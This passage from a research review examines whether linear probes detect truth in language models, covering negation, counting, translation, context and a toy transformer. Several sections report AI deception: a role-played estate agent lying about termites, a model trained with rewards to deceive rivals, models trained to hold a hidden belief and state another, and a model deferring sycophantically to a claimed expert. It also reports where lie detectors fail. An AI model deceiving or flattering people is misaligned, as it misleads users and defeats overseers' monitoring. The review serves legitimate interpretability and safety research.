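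The table also shows that a direction can classify sentences well but steer the model weakly. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from number comparisons classified Spanish sentences very well but had a fairly weak effect on the model's answers, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. Logistic regression was usually the weaker method for steering, a pattern that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to experiments from 2023.

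### Truth and the likelihood of a text

The bottom row of the table shows a control experiment. Marks and Tegmark used it to test whether their probes detected truth or only the probability the model assigned to the words. They generated 10,000 passages with an earlier model, LLaMA-13B, and ended each with either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. Because the passages did not state facts that could be true or false, a probe fitted to them should learn only to distinguish probable text from improbable text.

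This probe did well on the affirmative Spanish sentences, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal). For affirmative city sentences the correlation is 0.85. But for negated sentences it is negative, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B assigns the highest probability to "France" among countries, because "Paris" and "France" so often occur together, so the completed sentence is probable but false. On datasets like these, the probe for probable text did worse than chance, while probes fitted to sentences and their negations still separated true from false.

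This rules out the explanation that the truth probes simply measure how probable the model finds a sequence of words. The probes could still be tracking consensus in the training corpus. Almost every relevant page implies that "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, so a probe that tracked consensus perfectly would pass the likelihood control as easily as one that tracked the facts.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from related features such as "commonly believed". They do claim to have separated true statements from statements that are likely to appear in training data. This claim is right about particular strings of words, but not about whatever the training data asserts or implies.

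The control is also weaker for steering than for classification. The direction for probable text moved LLaMA-2-13B's answers by 0.70 and 0.54, even though it is a poor guide to truth overall. All the interventions used affirmative Spanish sentences, in which truth and probability are hardest to tell apart. The direction from cities and their negations had a larger effect, and including negations should have made it depend much less on probability. Still, a test on negated Spanish sentences would have been more informative.

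### One direction for truth and another that reverses

Marks and Tegmark found that negated and affirmative city sentences sometimes separate along quite different directions. They left open whether a model has one general truth direction or several narrow ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions explain the pattern. They approximate the activations a of a sentence as

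a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average for the sentence's dataset, τ is +1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which always points from false to true. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

For city sentences, the product τp is +1 for "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), and −1 for "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain". So t_P distinguishes sentences that pair a city with its own country from sentences that don't, whether or not they are negated. Marks and Tegmark had guessed at such a feature, which they called "close association". A model could acquire it just by learning which names occur together. To acquire the general direction,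 the model must also combine this association with the word "not".

The equation also explains why a probe fitted only to affirmative sentences may fail on negated ones. In affirmative sentences, truth shifts the activations along t_G + t_P, so that is the direction the probe finds. In negated sentences, truth shifts them along t_G − t_P. How well the probe works there depends on the product of the two directions:

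(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G is longer, the probe still ranks true negated sentences above false ones. If t_G and t_P are equally long, it cannot separate them, and if t_P is longer, it ranks them backwards. Vicidomini found a clear case of this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative sentences but only 0.08 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.95 on the negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) point out that the balance between the two directions shifts as the model processes a sentence, so the two-dimensional picture depends on the layer.

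Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with a version of LLaMA3-8B that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. They fitted their classifier, which combines the general direction with a measure of whether a sentence is negated, on five of six topics, and it was right about 94% of the time on the remaining one. The same two directions appeared in Google's Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B. The base version is the most relevant here because it comes closest to a text-only model, and its result shows that the two directions do not depend on later training.

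They also tested the classifier on lies. In one prompt, the model plays an estate agent trying to sell a house with hidden termites. When a buyer asks about insects, it denies knowing of any problem. Across many such scenarios, the classifier distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But the house is fictional, and the agent's denial is false only because the prompt stipulates termites, so in this case the classifier was detecting a conflict with the preceding text. The result is therefore no evidence of a link between the direction and the world, though it doesn't show that the model lacks a notion of truth either, since people also call such a denial false within the story.

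The general direction might be a combination of other features rather than a basic feature of the model. A reader of the Alignment Forum's summary of *Truth is Universal* suggested this, and Bürger agreed that the experiments could not rule it out, though the direction had worked on several unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

### Does the city probe detect a belief?

After criticising the early probes, Herrmann and Levinstein set out what a successful one would have to show. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four conditions for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

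- **Accuracy:** the state gives mostly correct verdicts on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts are logically consistent, extend to combinations of sentences, and do not change when somebody rewords a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, as a believer relies on beliefs, in working out what to write.

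The city probe easily meets the accuracy condition, but accuracy here means agreement with labels, and the labels also come from the written record. Marks and Tegmark took theirs from Geonames. Azaria and Mitchell used a downloaded list of cities, Wikipedia's list of inventors and a Forbes ranking of companies. If every reference work placed a city in the wrong country, the labels would repeat the mistake, and a probe that followed the record would be scored as correct. The number comparisons are an exception, since anyone can work out those labels by counting. They do not help much to distinguish truth from agreement with the record, because hardly anyone writes that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four.

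These labels are almost certainly right, since nobody seriously doubts that Bhopal is in India. But the corpus is right about the same facts, so the labels can't distinguish truth from agreement with the corpus. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that this problem is hard to avoid because a usable test needs settled, unambiguous facts, and on such facts truth coincides with properties like "true and believed by most Westerners".

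They considered asking for *reasonable* beliefs instead of accurate ones, because a researcher who controls a model's training text could deceive it completely, and its false beliefs might then be quite reasonable. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why a model succeeds. The second reason is weaker for a text-only model, which succeeds in training by predicting what people wrote, including false rumours.

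The evidence on coherence is mixed. Directions fitted to both affirmative and negated sentences work well on both kinds. But the accuracy of Bürger and colleagues' classifier fell to 75% on sentences joined by "and" or "or", which were not in its training data. That is well above chance but far below what we would expect from someone who understood the two halves and the word joining them.

Uniformity has stronger support, since a probe fitted to numbers works on Spanish words. But Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false city sentences after removing both t_G and t_P, so the model also has signals specific to that topic. Vicidomini found that a single direction reached an AUROC of 0.94 on well-known facts but only 0.64 on a mixture of more obscure and varied statements. A probe that could use all the activations reached 0.84 on the same mixture, so the activations contained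 much of the information, but not along one direction. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves saw weak evidence against uniformity in how the city directions change under negation.

The interventions are good evidence that the model uses the truth direction, but only for the narrow task of judging whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain, and a researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the belief to give advice. Marks and Tegmark measured only the words TRUE and FALSE. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that directions specific to one domain steered a model substantially better than general ones. The steering mostly made the model more confident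 of answers it already had right, rather than correcting wrong ones.

A model could pass the umbrella test perfectly while representing only what most writers in its training text agree on. Nearly everyone who writes about umbrellas agrees that they keep people dry, and a model that represented only this agreement would still need that representation to give good advice.

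## Where truth probes stop working

A probe that separates true from false sentences about cities almost perfectly may rank false ones above true ones once the sentences contain "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with 33 billion weights. They trained it on sentences about some topics, tested it on another, and kept the best of ten attempts. They then negated some of the test sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and switched the labels to match. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers they tried.

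| Topic | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The extra training included affirmative sentences on the test topic and negated sentences on the other topic. Even so, the classifier did only slightly better than guessing.

An accuracy of 37% is more informative than 50%, which is what a classifier that had learned nothing relevant would score. Reversing this classifier's answers would have made it right 63% of the time. It had picked up something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

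Their result is open to three explanations, and so is every other failure of this kind:

- **Missing representation:** the model has nothing that marks the new sentences as true or false.
- **Several representations:** the model marks truth in different ways for different kinds of statement, and the probe found only one of them.
- **Wrong feature:** the model has a suitable representation, but the probe learned something else that happened to match its labels.

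Levinstein and Herrmann favoured the last of these possibilities for the probes they tested. Deciding between the possibilities requires further experiments, and the answer differs from case to case.

### How "not" takes effect inside a model

Poulis and colleagues studied how truth directions change within a model by fitting a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They used statements that take progressively more steps to check.

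| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
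| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted to F0 separated true from false almost perfectly on new F0 sentences. But between layers 4 and 10, the probes' AUROC on the negated sentences of F1 was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, probes fitted to F0 also worked well on F1.

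The two directions that Bürger and colleagues proposed explain this reversal. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general truth direction for only about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounts for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounts for more than the reversing one, which is fading. Bürger and colleagues measured at layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as one stage of a transition across layers rather than a lasting property of truth directions.

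The early probes are probably capturing the "close association" between city and country that Marks and Tegmark guessed at. "Paris is not in France" scores high because the model has not yet combined that association with the "not". Poulis and colleagues instead describe the early probes as capturing polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. But every F1 sentence contains "not", so polarity alone could not separate them and produce an AUROC near 0.

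Weaker models may never complete this step. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports a similar test on eight Llama models, with probes fitted to affirmative sentences and tested on their negations. The probes beat chance on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the version of Llama-3.1-70B that Meta trained to follow instructions. The paper therefore attributes Levinstein and Herrmann's result to the model rather than the probe. As a control, the researchers also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes for sentences about animals then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so a probe cannot create the separation by itself.

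But this study counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and probes each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Some of the smaller models' apparent weakness may come from probing too early a layer. Levinstein and Herrmann used only the last nine layers of a model trained only to predict text, which may have been too late. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes lose accuracy more sharply in the late layers of such models than in those of chat models.

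In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) fitted a new probe of Azaria and Mitchell's type to negated sentences, rather than transferring an old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, it separated true from false as well as a probe for the original sentences did. At least in reasonably capable models, then, the early probes most likely failed on negation because they learned the wrong feature, even though a representation of truth was present.

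### Counting and arithmetic

In counting, by contrast, the signal is weak even when the probe is trained on the task itself. Probes fitted to counts over two cities reached an AUROC of about 1.0 on new examples of the same kind. With three cities, the AUROC fell to about 0.8, and it changed little with four or five. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't really count in the two-city task, because it can check each city separately. A probe fitted to two-city counts scored only 0.57 on five-city counts, while one fitted to five-city counts scored 0.82.

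Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. At layer 25, true and false equations with one operation formed separate groups, but the groups overlapped more with each added operation. A probe fitted to equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

These failures are evidence against a coherence signal as much as against a truth signal. The claim that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany follows from five simple facts about where the cities are, and the probes are almost perfect on facts of that kind. Any other count would contradict those facts. A signal for how well a statement fits with everything else the model has absorbed, or for what the corpus implies, should therefore be high for the right count and low for a wrong one. If the model has no strong signal for truth, coherence or what the corpus implies, the question of whether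 it represents truth or mere coherence doesn't arise for such statements.

The search may have missed a representation of truth because it was limited. Poulis and colleagues probed only the last token, looked only for linear patterns, and did not check whether the models could answer the counting questions. Longer counts also make longer sentences, which may contribute to the drop. The models also had to finish counting in a single pass over the sentence, whereas a person would go through the list one city at a time.

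The same experiments also gave good evidence of a shared representation. At layer 25, a probe fitted only to one-operation sums separated true from false statements about cities, including negated and joined ones, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Familiarity with city names could not have helped the probe learn that direction. When the model can check a statement in one pass, it apparently represents correct sums and correctly remembered facts in a similar way.

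### Misspelt and translated sentences

In their main experiment, Haller and colleagues changed the wording of each sentence but kept its content. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated sentences into French and Spanish. They refitted the probe after each change, so poor transfer could not explain a lower score.

They then compared the probe's AUROC with the perplexity of the altered text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is the exponential of the average loss per token. They used it to estimate how much a sentence differs from the training text. For OLMo, whose training text is public, they confirmed that perplexity is closely related to how often a sentence's word sequences occur in that text.

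In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and lost accuracy as perplexity rose. On a set of exam questions, accuracy fell about as steeply for the questions the model had answered correctly as for the full set. Translation reduced accuracy more than the change in perplexity would suggest, since the translated sentences were almost as predictable as the originals.

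A truth probe's signal weakens when statements are misspelled or translated. A misspelling doesn't change the facts, which other claims a statement agrees with, or how many pages imply it, so the signal must depend partly on how familiar the wording is. None of the candidates for what a truth probe follows would lead us to expect that. Some of the decline may occur because a typo can hide which city a sentence is about, and people also struggle to judge sentences they can barely read. This explanation fits translation less well, although machine translation also introduces errors.

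Size did not help in this experiment. The decline was more than twenty times as steep in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, as in the much smaller Gemma-3 4B. This does not contradict the other study's finding that larger models handle negation more consistently, because a model may apply "not" correctly in a clean sentence and still fail to recognise a mangled one.

### Directions that change with the setting

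Putting a question around a statement changes its truth direction. Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then compared the new direction with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles, and −1 for opposites. For the simple factual tasks, F0 to F2, the similarity was close to 0. Yet different wordings of the question produced directions that closely matched one another.

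Most of the change disappeared when the researchers left out the "Answer" at the end, so the change may reflect the model preparing to give a verdict. The question also helped some probes transfer. A probe fitted to one-operation sums now separated the simple factual statements perfectly, though counting remained as hard as before.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that a statement's score also depends on supporting and contradicting sentences placed before it, and that moving a premise's representation along the truth direction affects the score of the statement that depends on it. We would expect this if the model used the direction to work out which statements are consistent with each other. But sentences that should have made no difference often changed the score too, which neither truth nor coherence explains.

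In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that models have several representations of truth. They had three models answer questions from seven tasks, covering trivia, biology, reading comprehension and school mathematics, and trained probes on each task to predict whether an answer was correct. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and most probes did badly on other tasks. Two similar general-knowledge tasks were an exception: their directions had a similarity above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. A probe trained on six tasks did not work well on the seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the six separate directions.

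"Orthogonal" overstates these results. A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of the activations in their main model, typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Their labels record whether the model's *own answer* was right. A model that represented an answer as false might not have given it, so these probes may measure something closer to confidence. A model may be unsure about a sum and about a protein for largely different reasons.

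*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* identifies another problem with cosine similarity, which gives every dimension equal weight. Activations vary a lot along fewer than a hundred directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, where a probe's weights scarcely affect its scores. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them. The probes would rank sentences almost identically, but their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, which suggests they are near-opposites. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives a similarity of 0.995.

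The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The strong fit is partly expected, because the weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test sentences. Still, the result shows that low cosine similarity is poor evidence for separate representations.

### General and specific directions side by side

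The same paper fitted probes for Llama-3.3-70B to five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A single probe fitted to all five kinds and to these cases of deference did well on all of them.

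So when a probe fails to transfer, it may have missed a general direction. The researchers next removed several general directions from the activations and found further directions that worked in one domain but did little better than chance elsewhere. They conclude that a model has general directions, directions specific to one domain, and directions that cover some domains but not others.

A probe that works across all domains may just be adding up several domain-specific representations, so its success doesn't prove that the model has one general representation of truth. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe fitted to all seven of their tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes.

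The steering experiment in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* supports the same conclusion. On 1,024 factual questions, pushing Llama-3.1-8B along a domain-specific direction raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while pushing it along the general direction lowered that ratio by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the general direction included flattery, which has little to do with factual questions. But the paper suggests that probes may build the general direction out of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes.

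Some of the division in how a model represents truth arises after it has learned to predict text. In two Llama models, probes fitted to ordinary statements detected flattery with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions, which had learned only to predict text, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same drop only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly. A probe's failure in a chat model is therefore weak evidence about a model trained only to predict text, which may represent truth in a more unified way.

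If a model does have several representations of truth, this is evidence against the view that it represents coherence more than against the view that it represents truth. One signal could track the facts of geography and another the facts of chemistry. But a coherence signal would have to detect conflicts between claims about geography and claims about chemistry, which two separate signals could not do by themselves. Separate signals would not be evidence against the view that the model represents the consensus of its corpus, since it could record what most writers think about each subject separately.

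The fictional statements are harder to reconcile with the idea that probes detect correspondence. They include "Peter Pan can fly", which the researchers label true, and a claim that Captain America's real name is Tony Stark, which they label false. A probe trained only on statements about the real world largely agreed with these labels, so it did not separate the kind of claim found in Schlick's fairy story from the kind found in his chemistry textbook. However, people also call "Peter Pan can fly" true within the story, and the story's existence is a fact about the world. The result still suggests that the probe's direction tracks what the relevant texts support, whether or not those texts describe anything real.

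### Sentences about places that do not exist

Truth probes can also fail on statements that the model has no basis for judging. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* creates such statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". These names almost certainly did not appear in the training data of the 16 models it studies, which have 3 to 14 billion weights. Probes built to separate true from false often confidently classified these statements as true or false. Probes with a third category, "neither", did considerably better.

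The researchers also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and that the models had a separate signal for "neither". If the two directions had been opposites, a single scale from false to true would have captured both, and a sentence that the model could not judge might have fallen in the middle.

The properties a probe might track apply differently to a sentence about Staakess, a city that does not exist. The sentence corresponds to nothing, and the corpus has no consensus on it. It is consistent with everything else the model has absorbed, but none of that supports it, just as "tomorrow is Wednesday" does not support "Joan is sitting". A signal that puts such sentences in a separate class looks more like a record of what the text supports than of how things are.

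A sensible person would use the same three categories without losing track of what is true. The signal may also reflect only that the names are unfamiliar. Real events that happened after a model's training would make a better test, because statements about them are true or false even though the model has never read about them. The paper recommends using such examples in future work.

### When two labels always agree

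A probe can fail even when the information is clearly present, if its training labels fit two descriptions equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for the secret value using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true value is always the answer the model should give, so the probe's labels are the same whether the researcher wants it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

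In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. The probe's scores are the same numbers whichever of the two we take them to measure, so its AUROCs on those conversations must satisfy

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, but 0.994 for the answer the model was trained to give. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation recovered the truth from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

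This explains how a reversal can arise, but not how often. The prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. That probe was also trained on about twice as many examples. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, the probes fitted to allies did not reverse. Steering Gemma along the recovered direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the model may not use this information when it answers.

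The failure on "not" has the same structure, because the labels "true" and "closely associated" match for affirmative sentences about cities but are opposite for negated ones.

Published probes often have this fault, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They tested eight probes for truth, lies or deception on prompts that set truth against some other feature:

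- **Obedience:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" follows the instruction but is wrong.
- **A character's belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains examples in which false answers earn points, which makes a false answer the more probable continuation.

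Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Many of them also failed to flag falsehoods when the model played someone like a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. The researchers then fitted a new probe to elementary facts and to answers that conflict with an instruction, and this probe passed all three tests. Including cases where the labels disagree therefore helps, but only for the features that a researcher thinks to separate.

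Greater capability doesn't remove the problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. When a prompt induced the lie, all four worked better in more capable models. But every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say something else.

When a probe has learned the wrong feature, we can't infer from its failure whether the model represents truth, coherence or neither. We can't infer this from a probe's success either, because truth and corpus consensus coincide on nearly all the statements in these experiments, as they did in the original city sentences. Von Klinski and colleagues, for instance, discarded every question on which the model's ordinary answer disagreed with the accepted facts. Adding more negations, sums or translations will not separate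 truth from consensus. If the two disagreed on every statement, a probe's AUROCs for them would sum to 1, so a high score for one would mean a low score for the other. To build such a test, a researcher needs claims on which most of the corpus is wrong, and an independent way of knowing that it is.

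## A small transformer in which "true" means "frequent"

Researchers who write all of a model's training text know how every statement in it came about. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* to find out why learning to predict text would produce a truth direction. In their artificial world, the true answer to a question is the one that most often follows it.

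### Why truth might help with prediction

Their explanation starts from what they call the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis, which says that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represented the first claim as false could therefore give the second a higher probability. Azaria and Mitchell had instead expected corrections to follow a false statement.

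To check the hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions labeled as certain, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both certain-false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

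However, the "certain-false" label marks events that a text says did not happen, not statements that are false. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who created the labels for *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time". The stop is a certain-false event, even though the sentence may be true. The figures therefore show that denials cluster within articles, not that false claims do. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the texts as news articles, but according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who collected them for *MAVEN*, they are the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, where clusters of falsehoods are unlikely. The hypothesis is still plausible, because some writers are much less reliable than others, but this check hardly supports it.

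### The toy world

Each training text in the artificial world has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The subjects x and x′ stand for phrases like "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and the attributes y and y′ for answers like "Paris" and "British". A fixed function g gives the correct attribute for each subject.

To write a text, a program picks two subjects at random. With probability ρ, it gives them their correct attributes, g(x) and g(x′). Otherwise, it draws both attributes at random from the full set. True statements therefore appear together, as do false ones, which the hypothesis requires. The two kinds of text don't differ in style, so the only clue to which kind the model is processing is whether y matches g(x).

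Suppose a model has memorised g and must predict y′ after reading x y x′. We can calculate how much the clue reduces the model's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual token. Let n be the number of attributes, and assume n is large.

1. A model that ignores the clue does best by giving g(x′) a probability of about ρ and dividing the remaining 1 − ρ equally among the attributes. Its loss is −log ρ on true texts and −log((1 − ρ)/n) on false ones. The average is −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log n.
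2. A model that uses the clue gives g(x′) a probability of 1 on true texts, for a loss of 0. On false texts, it gives every attribute a probability of 1/n, for a loss of log n. The average is (1 − ρ) log n.
3. The difference is H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ), which is called the binary entropy of ρ.

With logarithms to base 2, the gain is in bits. If ρ = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the largest possible value. If ρ = 0.99, it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Most of this comes from the 1% of texts that are false, on which a model that ignored the clue would be confidently wrong.

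### How a mismatch becomes a direction

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a very simple version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their version has a single layer, which uses an operation called attention to average information from the tokens read so far. A learned matrix W determines what each token contributes to this average. A normalization step then rescales the resulting activations to a fixed length.

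In this model, every token has one entry in the activations for its role as an input and another for its role as a predicted output. Training gave W a clear structure. If we set its four main coefficients to 1 for simplicity, a subject and an attribute contribute

W(x) = −in(x) + out(g(x))

W(y) = in(g⁻¹(y)) − out(y),

where g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs. For "France Paris", the sum is −in(France) + out(Paris) + in(France) − out(Paris), which is zero. The attribute that the model has stored for France cancels the one it has just read. For "France Rome", the sum is −in(France) + out(Paris) + in(Italy) − out(Rome), and nothing cancels.

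A linear probe cannot detect this difference before normalization. At that stage, each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. Together, "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" contain the same parts as "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so any linear probe gives the two true pairs the same total score as the two false ones. It therefore cannot score both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it.

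Normalization lets a linear probe detect the difference. When the model reads the attribute, its activations also contain a 1 for the attribute itself and a 1 for its position in the text. For a true pair, the squared length is 1 + 1 = 2. For a false pair, averaging over two tokens halves the four leftover entries, which add 4 × (1/2)² = 1, for a total of 3. Dividing by the length turns the position entry into 1/√2, or about 0.71, for true pairs and 1/√3, or about 0.58, for false ones. A probe that reads only this entry can separate them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the model has a linear truth direction at the attribute only with normalization.

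The rescaling also helps the model predict y′. Activations are shorter after a true pair, so normalization enlarges the entry for g(x′) and makes the prediction more confident. A second theorem states that g(x′) scores higher than every other token after a true pair but ties with g(x) after a false one. After "France Rome Spain", for instance, Madrid would tie with Paris.

A third theorem shows that three large training steps are enough to create the structure in W, apart from small errors, in a version without position entries. This works even if ρ = 1, when every training text is true and the gain H(ρ) is zero. In experiments with ρ = 1, the simple model separated true from false texts, although its training texts included no false ones. A truth direction can thus be a by-product of how a model stores facts, even when tracking truth brings no benefit. But when Ravfogel and colleagues also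 let the model learn which tokens to attend to, it learned to ignore the first pair, and no truth direction appeared.

### Memorisation first, truth later

The researchers next trained every part of a one-layer model on a world with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches of 128 texts, it had memorised g, and it gave g(x′) a probability close to 1 even after a false pair. A truth direction emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, and the probability of g(x′) after false pairs fell at about the same time. This order makes sense because the model cannot compare an attribute with a stored answer until it has stored one.

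When ρ was raised to 0.999, which reduces the gain to about 0.011 bits, the truth direction still appeared, but later. The same two phases appeared in small transformers with the feed-forward layers that real language models have. Ravfogel and colleagues trained these on pairs of English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, with both sentences in a pair either true or false.

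### Tests on pretrained models

Models trained on ordinary text fit the theory only partly. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete sentences about which language somebody speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences of this kind than after two true ones. Steering the model towards truth tended to raise the probability again. The hypothesis predicts both results, but a model that had only learned to continue patterns in its prompt would also be sensitive to false sentences.

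They also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developer, EleutherAI, saved during training. The table gives the share of facts the model completed correctly, the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true, and how much more uncertain the model's prediction was, measured by entropy, after false sentences than after true ones.

| Training step | Facts completed | Probe AUROC | Added uncertainty |
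|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Here the truth signal grew alongside the model's memory instead of appearing after it. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts. They found no evidence that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. They offer their circuit as one of several possible mechanisms. Vicidomini's measurements are slightly more encouraging for a model built on attention. In 14 small language models, attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers to the truth direction at the point where that direction was clearest.

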